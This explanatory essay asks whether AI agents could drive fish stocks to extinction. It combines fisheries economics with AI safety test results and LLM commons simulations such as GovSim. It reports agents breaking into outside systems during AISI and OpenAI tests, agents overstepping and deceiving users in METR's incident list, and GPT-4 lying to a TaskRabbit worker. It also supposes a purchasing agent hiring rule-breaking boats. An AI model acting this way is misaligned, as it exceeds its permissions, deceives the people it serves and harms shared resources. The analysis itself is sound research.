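AISI and OpenAI had both switched off safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. The safeguards OpenAI switched off included the instructions its products use to keep agents within bounds. After the attack, OpenAI repeated the test with those instructions and its ordinary product software, and found that attempts to break into other systems could fall more than 100-fold.

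This is a company's own early result about its own product, and it may not hold for other tasks. But a large drop is believable, since a few clear sentences had a large effect on Palisade's models as well. It makes the rates in these tests a poor guide to what a customer would see. A low rate can still add up, however. Suppose agents overstep in 8 per cent of difficult tasks, roughly AISI's overall figure, and ordinary safeguards cut this a hundredfold to 0.08 per cent. A company that sets its agents 10,000 such tasks a year would then expect

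10,000 × 0.0008 = 8

incidents a year. Whether this is tolerable depends on what an agent can reach when it oversteps. Eight padded expense claims are a nuisance, and eight emptied spawning grounds are not.

Even in the tests, the rate depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, and if that means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of the total. But more than 90 per cent of the agents on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. Most agents stayed out because they never came across the board, not because they refused. The 700 also did not decide independently, since they read each other's messages and copied each other's methods. One agent's discovery set off most of the attack, so running the same test again might produce no attack or a larger one.

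There is less evidence from real use than from tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped and deceived somebody, and in five it did things that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase records of their actions. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes most of the 24 incidents it took from public documents happened during real use.

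These figures can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed in the same period without incident. The list also depends on what companies publish, so a company that published nothing would appear to have no incidents. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 of the 24 public incidents, which probably reflects Anthropic's willingness to report them more than how its models compare with others.

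More cases came out after July. On the day AISI published its findings, a second testing firm reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to break into outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Several developers have now seen this, so one company's mistake can't explain it. But in nearly all of these tests, the testers had told the models to hack. An agent that is told to break into one computer and breaks into another has strayed less from its instructions than a purchasing agent that starts breaking into computers.

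The effect of an impossible task carries over best to other work. A cannery could easily set one by accident, for example by ordering forty tonnes of sardines by Friday at £600 a tonne when no boat that obeys the rules can sell them for less than £700. A human buyer would tell the cannery about the problem, but an agent that has learned in training that only a filled order earns a reward may keep looking until it finds a boat that breaks the rules. The cannery can reduce that risk by telling the agent to report any order it can't fill legally, and by not treating the report as a failure.

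## What it takes to fish a stock to extinction

The cannery's agent may find a boat that breaks the rules, but one boat can't fish a species to extinction. For an AI to do that, somebody has to keep paying for boats as the fish get scarcer, and the people who could call the boats back have to fail to do so. Economists have studied the finances of fishing since the 1950s. They modeled human fleets, but their model works just as well for a fleet directed by software.

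### Where the money runs out

A fish stock grows slowly when few fish are left to breed, and slowly again when the sea is so full that food runs short. If *B* is the weight of fish in the sea, *K* the weight the sea would hold without fishing, and *r* the growth rate when the fish have plenty of room, the stock grows each year by *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*). If *E* vessels are fishing and each takes a share *q* of the stock in a year, they remove *qEB*. So

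yearly change in the stock = *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*) − *qEB*

The biologist Milner Schaefer described the catch this way in 1954, and the economist H. Scott Gordon added the money. Suppose a vessel costs *c* a year and fish sell at *p* per tonne. The vessel's yearly profit is then *pqB* − *c*. Under open access, more vessels join as long as there is a profit to be made. They stop when it reaches zero, which happens at

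*B* = *c*/(*pq*)

Take a cod stock with *K* = 1,000,000 tonnes and *r* = 0.4, a price of $2,000 a tonne, and vessels that cost $1 million a year. Each vessel has to land 500 tonnes to break even. If it takes 0.1 per cent of the stock in a year (*q* = 0.001), it lands 500 tonnes when the sea holds 500,000. The number of vessels that keeps the stock at that level is

*E* = *r*(1 − *B*/*K*)/*q* = 0.4 × 0.5/0.001 = 200

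and together they land 100,000 tonnes a year. Now suppose better software helps each vessel find more fish, and nothing else changes:

| Share of the stock one vessel takes in a year | Vessels | Fish left in the sea (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.2% | 150 | 250,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.5% | 72 | 100,000 | 36,000 |
| 1% | 38 | 50,000 | 19,000 |

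If fish-finding becomes ten times better, the stock falls to 5 per cent of its unfished size. The fleet then lands less than a fifth of its former catch, and its owners are no richer, because in every row of the table the vessels only cover their costs.

However, *Bioeconomic Models*, from a manual by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives the model's prediction that the stock never reaches zero, because the remaining fish eventually become too thinly spread for the catch to pay for fuel and crew. It adds that the species survives only if the stock left at zero profit is large enough to keep breeding. Fifty thousand tonnes of cod probably is, but the last few hundred animals of a slow-breeding shark might not be.

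Ownership makes a bigger difference than software. A company that owned the whole stock and had the best fish-finding in the table would make the most money each year with 19 vessels instead of 38. They would land 99,750 tonnes, leave 525,000 in the sea, and earn about $180 million after costs. The open-access fleet, with the same software, leaves a tenth as many fish in the sea and makes no profit. According to *Building integrated models in environmental and natural resource economics*, this argument led governments to create private, tradable fishing quotas.

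Real fleets don't settle neatly at the zero-profit stock. In an FAO example, a fishery breaks even with 578 vessels but takes about 50 years to reach that number, as boats enter, lose money, leave and return. An owner who already has a boat will also keep fishing as long as the catch pays for fuel and wages. If those are half of his yearly cost, the stock in the last row of the table could fall to 25,000 tonnes before he stops. A government subsidy that covers half his costs has the same effect, and may last for decades.

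Scarcity can also raise the price. If cod became a luxury at $20,000 a tonne, the zero-profit stock would fall from 50,000 tonnes to 5,000. Some species die out in nets meant for others. The common skate disappeared from most of the Irish Sea because boats that made their living from other fish kept catching it, so they had no reason to stop as it became scarce.

### Fish that stay in schools

The model's most dangerous assumption is that a vessel's catch falls in proportion to the stock. Herring and anchovies swim in schools, so when half the fish are gone, there may be half as many schools, each as dense as before. A crew that can find the schools will then catch nearly as much as it used to.

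Fisheries scientists call this *hyperstability*. Hoyle (2023), in *Effort creep in tuna fishery stock assessments*, models it as a catch rate proportional to the stock raised to a power β, where β is less than 1. The earlier vessel, which lands 1,000 tonnes a year from a full sea and needs 500 to break even, does so when (*B*/*K*)^β = 0.5. With β = 1, that leaves 500,000 tonnes in the sea. With β = 0.5 it leaves 250,000, and with β = 0.1 only about 1,000. The break-even stock falls in this example because the fish stay together, without any improvement in the software.

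In the extreme case, β is zero and a vessel lands the same amount however few fish are left. If that amount is 600 tonnes a year, each vessel earns $200,000 a year until the fish are gone. Two hundred such vessels take 120,000 tonnes a year, which is more than the stock can ever replace. They would wipe out a full stock in about 26 years, and four hundred vessels would do so in six.

By about 1970, fleets with sonar and power-hauled nets had nearly wiped out the spring-spawning herring off Norway, one of the largest fish stocks in the world. The stock took some two decades to recover. The only thing that protects a schooling fish is that a small number of schools is hard to find in a large ocean. An AI that is good at finding schools would remove that protection, so it is a greater danger to herring than to cod, which usually live more scattered.

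### When the last fish is worth taking

Open access explains how people ruin a fishery without meaning to, but a sole owner may also have reason to ruin one on purpose. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark found that wiping out the stock can be the owner's most profitable plan if the last animals are still worth more than they cost to catch and the owner discounts future profits at a rate sufficiently above the stock's maximum growth rate.

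The reasoning is that fish in the sea are an investment. Suppose catching them costs next to nothing. An extra tonne left in the water adds *r*(1 − 2*B*/*K*) tonnes to next year's growth, while the money from selling it would earn interest at some rate δ. The owner does best to fish the stock down until the two are equal, which is at

*B* = (*K*/2)(1 − δ/*r*)

For the cod stock above, an owner who doesn't discount at all keeps 500,000 tonnes. At 10 per cent a year he keeps 375,000, at 20 per cent 250,000, and at 40 per cent none. No ordinary business discounts at 40 per cent, so cod are fairly safe from a patient owner. Clark was thinking of blue whales, which multiply so slowly that an ordinary return on other investments can exceed their growth rate. In theory, a whaling company might make more money by killing them all and banking the proceeds.

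Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) later narrowed the conditions in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* by dropping the assumption that the benefit rises in proportion to the catch. They found that extinction is then the best plan only if the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential and the stock is already small. Cropper widened the conditions in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, which added that if a species can't survive below some minimum number, a small enough stock is worth finishing off at any discount rate. An owner who would never have wiped out a healthy stock may therefore have good financial reasons to take what remains after ordinary overfishing has depleted it.

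The AI in the proverb presumably cares about fish, not interest, so suppose its goal is to land as many tonnes as possible over all future years, counting each year equally. The stock's growth, *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*), is greatest when *B* is half of *K*. Here, that growth is 100,000 tonnes a year. This is the *maximum sustainable yield*, the largest catch the AI can take every year without shrinking the stock. The AI would fish the stock down to 500,000 tonnes and hold it there. Knowing more about cod would help it hold the stock at that level, but would give it no reason to go lower.

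A deadline changes the plan. If the same system is told to land as much cod as it can within ten years, and it has enough boats, its best plan is to take 500,000 tonnes at the start, 100,000 a year for ten years, and the remaining 500,000 on the last day. That comes to 2 million tonnes, twice what it would get by emptying the sea at once. Its fishing would look restrained for ten years, until the last day's catch wiped out the cod.

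The goal and the horizon therefore decide whether the stock survives, and people usually set both. A manager who writes "by the end of 2036" in an order probably wants tidy accounts, and may not realize he has told the agent to treat cod as worthless from 2037. Rivals shorten an agent's horizon even if its owner sets no deadline.

### The cod off Newfoundland

People made every decision in the best-known collapse, that of the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) records that catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, fell through the 1970s and recovered a little in the 1980s. The weight of breeding fish dropped rapidly in the early 1990s and reached its lowest point in 1995, three years after the government closed the main fishery.

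Scientists still disagree about how much of this was due to fishing. In an ordinary year, natural causes would have killed less than a third of adult cod, but the government estimates that around 1992 to 1994 the natural death rate was high enough to kill about 92 per cent in a year. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991.

Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, tested another explanation, that too few young cod had been joining the stock. They found no such shortfall in six Canadian cod populations, although their method would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20 per cent. They also found that young cod died in large numbers wherever adults did, as one would expect if crews were throwing small fish back dead and not reporting them. They extended the comparison to 20 stocks in *Hypotheses for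 the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* and found very heavy fishing in the years before each stock's low point. The few remaining fish could still produce plenty of young.

The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Some of the deaths counted as "natural" in a statistical model may have been cod that crews killed and dumped, which never appeared in anyone's landings. The Canadian government blames both the cold and overfishing for the collapse of the wider ecosystem. The safest conclusion seems to be that decades of heavy fishing left the cod with no reserve for a run of bad years.

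The cod didn't go extinct. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024, after 32 years, and in 2026 the government put the breeding stock at 542,000 tonnes, in what it calls the Healthy Zone. The stock's rating improved partly because scientists lowered their estimate of how many cod a healthy stock should contain. For the 2026–27 season, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* allows a commercial catch of 59,000 tonnes. The people who chose that figure had read an assessment that gave the stock a 36 per cent chance of shrinking by 2029 if boats took about 43,000 tonnes a year, and a 44 per cent chance if they took about 64,000.

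### What better equipment has done so far

Boats have been getting better at finding fish for as long as anyone has measured it. Eigaard and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Technological development in fisheries management* that new technology raises the share of a stock a vessel can catch by an average of 3.2 per cent a year. Hoyle cites a later review by Palomares and Pauly, in which most of the 51 estimates were between 2 and 4 per cent.

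The gains come partly from practice. In Australia's northern prawn fishery, satellite navigation alone raised a trawler's fishing power by 4 per cent, according to an earlier study that Hoyle quotes. Adding a plotter, which draws the boat's track on a chart, brought the gain to 7 per cent in the first year and 12 per cent by the third, as skippers learned to use it. Software that is already trained might shorten that learning period.

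At 3.2 per cent a year, fishing power doubles in 22 years and rises tenfold in about 73. To get from the top row of the table to the bottom within a decade, it would have to grow by about 26 per cent a year. AI may speed up this growth, but some evidence suggests that is harder than it looks. In the western and central Pacific, tuna fleets set rafts adrift and wait for fish to gather under them. The buoys on these rafts now carry satellite trackers, and sensors that use sound to estimate how much fish is below. *Examining Indicators of Effort Creep in the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery* (Hamer and Teears, 2026) found that the catch per net set around a raft or other floating object rose clearly from 1990 to about 2007, as tracked rafts spread. It has hardly changed since then, even though the sound sensors have become standard.

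They suggest that the sensors may not be very accurate and that stricter rules on access stopped boats from following their rafts from one country's waters to the next. They also warn that better equipment could be hiding a decline in the stock, though the latest estimates show that skipjack, the main species, has been fairly stable since 2010.

Most AI in fishing today is tool AI. Suppliers use machine learning to estimate the tonnes of tuna under a buoy from its echoes, and satellite data and ocean models help fleets predict where fish will be. A captain or a company then decides where to send the boat. If these tools help to overfish a stock, the harm is done on instruction or, more often, by competing owners together without any of them wanting it.

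People also use AI to monitor fishing boats. In 2024, Fernando Paolo and colleagues, working with the group Global Fishing Watch, used it to detect ships in satellite images. They found that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels don't appear in public tracking systems. Many of these vessels aren't required to broadcast their position, so being untracked doesn't make them illegal, but the finding shows how much fishing used to go on out of public sight.

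### Which stocks are in trouble

Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that in June 2026 FAO classed 37.6 per cent of the world's fish stocks as overfished. An overfished stock is too small to provide its maximum sustainable yield, but it is still far from extinct. By weight, 72.6 per cent of the landings that FAO assessed came from stocks it considers sustainable, because these tend to be the large ones.

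The share of overfished stocks is rising. It was about 35 per cent in FAO's previous review, which Robinet (2025) reported on for UN News. The comparison isn't exact, though. According to MSC (2026), which runs a well-known label for sustainable seafood, FAO has changed its method and now splits up stocks that it used to group together. European hake in the Mediterranean, for example, used to count as one stock and now counts as twelve. The total went from around 500 stocks to 2,665, so some of the apparent rise in overfishing may only reflect the new way of counting.

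A more basic disagreement is whether the catch has fallen. FAO's figures put the world's wild catch at between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s. Daniel Pauly, one of the two reviewers Hoyle cites, told UBC, his university, that catches had been falling by 1.2 million tonnes a year since 1996. His figures include an estimate of what countries don't report. If he is right, fleets have been catching less with better equipment, as in the lower rows of the table. *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources* (Rousseau, Watson and colleagues, 2019) found that fishing capacity and effort had more than doubled since 1950 everywhere except in the most industrialised regions.

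Advanced equipment does not seem to be the main cause of overfishing. Tuna fleets are among the best equipped, yet 87 per cent of tuna and similar stocks were sustainable in 2021, according to Iiyama, of the Japanese research centre JIRCAS, who credits the international bodies that manage them. Manuel Barange, the head of fisheries at FAO, told Mongabay that illegal fishing gets too much of the blame and that the biggest problem is weak management. Tuna fishing brings in enough money to fund stock surveys and rules, but fishing for sardinella, a cheap fish that people eat in Senegal, does not.

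For AI, this suggests monitoring stocks of cheap fish. An agent that seeks the lowest price per tonne will favor stocks that nobody can afford to count, where a collapse would take longest to detect.

### What an agent would have to get hold of

A fishing agent needs money, ships, crews, a port that will take its fish, and buyers. Money is the easiest of these to get while fish are plentiful. With the best fish-finding in the table, the first vessel would land 10,000 tonnes in a year, worth $20 million against a cost of $1 million. The remaining $19 million could pay for nineteen more vessels.

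Once a stock is badly depleted, catching the rest loses money. Suppose an agent wanted every last cod, whatever the cost, and started from the 50,000 tonnes at which ordinary boats give up. Forty vessels would only just offset the stock's growth, so suppose it sends eighty. They would take about 17 years to reduce the stock from 50,000 tonnes to 50. They would cost nearly $1.4 billion and earn about $200 million from the fish, so the agent would need some $1.2 billion from elsewhere. That is for one stock of one species. The ocean has many thousands of species of fish, most of which nobody wants to buy, so fishing them all to extinction would cost an AI far more, and sales would recover little of it.

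Earning even a little money was hard for the first agents that tried. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and set prices, but it sold metal cubes for less than it paid, gave discounts to people who asked nicely, and lost money. Later that year, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked another version into giving away most of its stock.

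Agents have improved much since then, and it would be unwise to rely on them being bad at business. The more lasting lesson is that the shop in San Francisco needed people to fill its shelves, and a fishing fleet needs far more people. Someone has to mend the nets, gut the fish and fix the engine in a storm, and no company yet runs deep-sea trawlers without a crew.

An agent can hire people. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight, though the testers had to carry out some of the steps for it. Since early 2026, a site called RentAHuman has let agents book people for errands. But a skipper who takes a trawler into a closed area can lose his licence, a risk that someone photographing a shopfront for $20 doesn't face, so he will want to know who is paying and who will answer for it. The boat also needs an owner, insurance,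 and a country that will register it, each of which requires a signature from a person or a company.

That makes a fleet with no human behind it very unlikely for now. It does much less to prevent harm by means nobody requested, because the cannery's agent can use the company's bank account, reputation and contracts with skippers, and nobody who deals with the agent has any reason to ask whether a person approved the order.

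### How long there is to react

Suppose 200 vessels are fishing the example stock when it stands at 500,000 tonnes, and a new program doubles the share of the stock that each vessel catches. If they all keep fishing, they will reduce the stock to 250,000 tonnes in five years, at which point they stop making money. That leaves time for several yearly surveys and a debate with the minister.

If the program instead improved fish-finding tenfold, the same 200 vessels would reduce the stock from 500,000 tonnes to 50,000 in about 16 months. No recorded advance in fishing technology comes close to that improvement. But new equipment used to spread from boat to boat over years, and a software update could reach the whole fleet overnight. The danger is greatest where the boats already exist, because nobody has to build or charter them.

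The warning may also come late. Many stock estimates rely on how much each boat catches, and Hoyle shows that if equipment improves and scientists don't allow for it, the stock looks healthier than it is. If equipment improves by 3.2 per cent a year, catches per boat could stay level for ten years while the stock shrinks by 27 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, the stock could shrink by 61 per cent. Survey ships that fish the same way every year avoid this problem, but they cost money, and Canada's 2025 survey was incomplete.

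A regulator can limit how much boats fish or how much they land. Eight Pacific island countries and Tokelau limit how much boats fish for tuna. They agree on a total number of fishing days a year, divide it among themselves, and sell the days to fishing companies. A limit on fishing weakens as boats get better at catching fish. In the example, a government that kept the stock at 500,000 tonnes by licensing 200 vessels would have to cut the number to 100 once each vessel became twice as good. A limit on the catch doesn't have this weakness, but it has to be lowered when the stock falls. A quota of 100,000 tonnes is sustainable with 500,000 tonnes in the sea. With 400,000, the stock grows by only 96,000 tonnes a year, so the same quota shrinks it, slowly at first and then faster.

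Satellite tracking helps enforce either kind of limit. Hamer and Teears found that Pacific logbooks had increasingly recorded time spent searching for tuna as travel, which made it look as if the boats were fishing less. Satellite positions gave a better measure of how much they fished. A boat can switch off its tracker, as the cannery's cheap suppliers do, but it still has to land its fish somewhere. Under an international agreement in force since 2016, ports can turn away foreign vessels they suspect of illegal fishing. A World Trade Organization agreement that took effect in September 2025 restricts subsidies to boats that fish illegally or target overfished stocks.

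These controls work no matter who planned the trip, but only if governments are willing to use them and the fish pass through a participating port. The agent looking for the cheapest sardines would have a strong reason to use a port that doesn't participate.

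## What AI agents do when they share a simulated fishery

Researchers have also given several language models a shared stock of simulated fish, let each one decide how much to take, and recorded how long the stock lasted. The agents already have boats and know how to fish, so these experiments test only whether they deplete the stock, not whether they would learn to fish in the first place.

### Five fishermen and a lake

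Most of this work builds on GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of one model play fishermen who share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Every month, each agent privately chooses its catch. A moderator then announces all five catches, and the agents talk. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. If less than 5 tonnes are left, fishing ends permanently.

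A run lasts at most twelve months, but the instructions give its length only as "many months", so the agents cannot plan to take everything just before it ends. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne, and each agent's stated goal is to earn as much as it can in the long run.

If the lake holds *h* tonnes and the group catches *x*, the next month starts with

2(*h* − *x*) tonnes, or 100 if that is smaller

The stock therefore holds steady as long as the group takes no more than half of it. In a full lake that means 50 tonnes, or 10 for each agent. Suppose each agent tries to take 12 instead:

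| Month | Fish at the start | Caught | Left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If each agent takes two extra tonnes a month, the lake is empty in three months. Each agent catches 32 tonnes in total, instead of the 120 it could have caught over the year.

The agents face the same temptation as the five herring companies. If an agent takes one tonne over its limit, the lake has two tonnes less fish the next month. If all five share that loss equally, the agent's share is 0.4 tonnes, so it still gains 0.6 tonnes overall.

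### How often the fish survived

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models by their own count, although their list has sixteen names. They ran the fishery alongside two other scenarios with the same mathematics, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river. Each model had five runs in each scenario, and these are the combined results:

| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months (of 15) | Average months survived |
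|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

The models did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, so the combined figures understate how well they managed the fishery. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated only the fishery, with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo kept the fish alive for the full year every time, as did DeepSeek-V3, a newer model that anyone can download. The smaller models all emptied the lake within about two months.

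Three runs are few, but the same models passed and failed as before. Among the models that passed, each GPT-4-turbo agent caught the full 120 tonnes, while each GPT-4o agent caught only 71, so GPT-4o kept the lake healthy partly by giving up a lot of income.

GPT-4o-mini was among the models that failed. Its five agents each caught exactly 20 tonnes in the first month, a fifth of the lake's fish, and left none. They may have simply divided the stock fairly when they should have divided its growth. They couldn't discuss this until after the first catch, when the fish were already gone.

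### Talk and a one-sentence hint

To test how much conversation mattered, Piatti and colleagues stopped agents running on the four best models from talking to each other. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22 per cent compared with those that could. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch.

Discussion can also persuade a careless agent to fish less, if enough fish remain. Curvo and colleagues had different models share a lake. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others explained the problem, and the fish survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the fish survived in only one run of three, and with three GPT-4o-mini agents they never did. But when one GPT-4o-mini agent shared the lake with four GPT-4-turbo agents, the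 fish population collapsed after about four months.

In a harder test of GPT-4o, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs, the established agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

They also tested *universalisation*, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. In one sentence added to each agent's memory, they told it that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. In the reproduction, GPT-4o-mini went from collapsing the fish stock in a month to a perfect score.

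This is a large effect for one sentence, but it is weak evidence that moral reasoning caused it. The sentence also gave the sustainable catch, which the agents would otherwise have had to work out, so they may have followed that number without considering the others. Researchers could test this by asking the moral question without supplying the number.

### When there is less to go round

The fish in GovSim's lake can double every month, whereas the cod in the earlier example could grow by at most 40 per cent a year. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens as a shared resource regrows more slowly. It used stored electricity instead of fish, but the electricity regrows along the same kind of curve as a fish stock, fastest when the store is half full.

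Four agents each need 10 kilowatt-hours a night and have a daytime surplus of 7.25, so together they need another 11 kilowatt-hours from the shared reserve. They can't talk or see what the others have taken. Each has instructions to keep its own supply going and a warning that heavy use can leave less for the group. The researchers changed only how fast the reserve regrew, and ran GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 for 24 rounds at a time.

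All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could regrow by 11 kilowatt-hours or more a round, but they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs when it could regrow by at most 9.17. Nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half of the run and affected the agents that had caused them.

The sacrifice needed to avoid this was small. The gap between 11 and 9.17 is 1.83 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.46 per agent, which is less than 5 per cent of a night's demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely selfish but patient users would preserve the reserve. The models' behaviour looked more like that of selfish users who cared less about later rounds, but this resemblance doesn't establish why they behaved this way. They may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrows, or expected the others to drain it.

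### Agents that write their own laws

People who share a fishery can make rules and enforce them. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave agents on GovSim's lake the same power. They could propose laws as short computer programs, preview each law's effects, and vote. Laws that passed took effect automatically and could cap catches, fine offenders, move savings between agents, or expel a member.

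Rehm also gave the agents a reason to keep fishing. Each needed 7 tonnes a round, and any agent that couldn't cover this from its catch or savings starved and left the game. The five together needed 35 tonnes. Eight models played under three conditions, with 40 runs for each result:

| Lake's final capacity | Sustainable catch | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
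| 100 tonnes | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 tonnes | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 tonnes | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

When fish were plentiful, the power to make laws raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time in a single comparison, but Rehm made six, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21 per cent. The benefit is therefore plausible but not firmly established. When fish were scarce, the power to make laws hardly raised the success rate.

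In the harshest condition, a full lake could feed exactly four agents (4 × 7 = 28). The agents understood this well enough to propose bills expelling members, but they almost always voted them down. Many of the bills would also have expelled more agents than necessary. Of the 118 that named their targets, 91 would have removed two or more agents at once, and only one of those 91 passed.

Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the success rate to 15 per cent, though with so few runs this could have been chance. A shared savings fund worth 100 tonnes raised it to 27.5 per cent, and in ten of those eleven successful runs all five agents were still there at the end. The fund helped because the agents could use it to cover a shortage without deciding whom to expel. Rehm counted a run as a success if no agent starved, even if the agents had expelled someone.

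### Groups too large to negotiate

A real ocean has far more than five users. To study larger groups, Willis, Zhao and colleagues had each model write a strategy in words and then turn it into a program (*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, 2026). The programs could play many games without further calls to the model. They required some strategies to serve the group and others to serve only the player using them. In the game closest to fishing, a restrained player takes half of its equal share of the stock and a greedy one takes its full share. If everyone is greedy, nothing is left to regrow.

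Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 people who use these strategies and tend to copy whoever is earning more. People in groups of 4 ended up scoring 91 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible total) to 100 (the best). In groups of 64, they scored 15, and about four in five had chosen selfish strategies.

Small groups help because generous players sometimes end up together, do well, and attract imitators. If half the population is generous, a random group of 4 is entirely generous one time in 16. For a group of 64, the chance is one in 2⁶⁴, or about one in 18 billion billion. A generous player in a large group almost always has greedy neighbours who earn more.

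The simulation supports the claim that competition causes the damage, because users switch to greedier software even though nobody wants to ruin the stock. But it leaves out conversation, penalties and any motive other than profit for choosing a strategy. Willis and colleagues also mention a real case in which programs collecting training text for language models competed to download it from small code-hosting sites and knocked some of them offline.

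### Whether better reasoning helps

The larger models did better in the original GovSim, and Rehm found that more reasoning also helped on average. When the agents could reason at length before proposing and voting, their success rate in the harshest condition rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The agents expelled somebody in all eleven successful runs.

Results varied widely around the average, though. GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 Mini went from no successes to three in five, while Qwen 3.5 Flash went from lasting about ten rounds to fewer than three. In the electricity experiment, more reasoning clearly helped only Gemini. Its reserve was on average about 46 per cent below the level at which it grows fastest, but only 10 per cent below with more reasoning. GPT and Grok didn't improve.

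Rehm also cites studies of other shared-resource games in which stronger reasoners cooperated less. This may be because an agent that reasons can work out that the group has to leave 50 tonnes in the lake, or that taking an extra tonne for itself brings a net gain of 0.6.

A model's age and size don't reliably predict whether it will overfish, either. In Rehm's runs with a full lake and no laws, GPT-5.4 Mini survived every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5, also a small recent model, lasted fewer than three rounds on average. Most of the models in these 2026 experiments are their makers' smaller and cheaper ones, so we can't tell from the results whether the most capable models would keep the fish alive.

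### How much depends on the wording

Small changes to the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishery but changed the setting to a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents have to remove it. Several models that had emptied the lake within two months kept the house liveable for the whole year. Some of them discussed taking turns, which they had never done in the fishery.

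Descriptions of the other agents matter too. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents that they were on good or bad terms with one another. Agents told they were on good terms got clearly better results than those told they were on bad terms in 10 of 12 comparisons. But compared with not mentioning relations, describing them as good helped some models and hurt others.

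Rehm found the largest swing. In the harshest condition, agents voted for their own expulsion 34 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The results also depended on how the ballot presented the law. The same expulsion passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent who would be expelled, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis.

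These results make it hard to say that a model is greedy or restrained by nature. A company that tests its fishing agent with one set of instructions can't assume the agent will behave the same way after a manager rewrites them.

The models have probably also read about the problem. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the "tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968, and any large collection of text is likely to discuss how people ruin shared resources. A model might therefore recognise the lake as a textbook puzzle and give the expected answer, which would make it look more careful than it would be in a real fishery. The many early collapses suggest that reading about the tragedy isn't enough to avoid it. But GovSim's code and instructions have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on the test itself, and a good score from one of them deserves some suspicion.

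### Failures of restraint

These agents had the right to fish from the start and could ask for the whole lake in the first month. They didn't have to study oceanography, raise money or hire a crew. When they emptied the lake, they took too much of what they could already reach, which is no evidence that an AI would expand its fleet or its knowledge by itself.

They also failed at their assigned task in GovSim, which was to earn as much as possible in the long run. An agent that helped empty the lake in a month earned about $20,000, when it could have earned $120,000. Even an owner who cared only about money would have had good reason to complain.

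Competition explains some of this, but probably not all. Piatti and colleagues also asked the models to choose a catch without any group discussion, and even the best model chose a sustainable one no more than 30 per cent of the time. Scores on these questions accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long the models survived in the simulation. That suggests many agents overfished because they misunderstood the lake, rather than to catch the fish before their rivals did. A run in which one agent owned the whole lake would help separate the two explanations.

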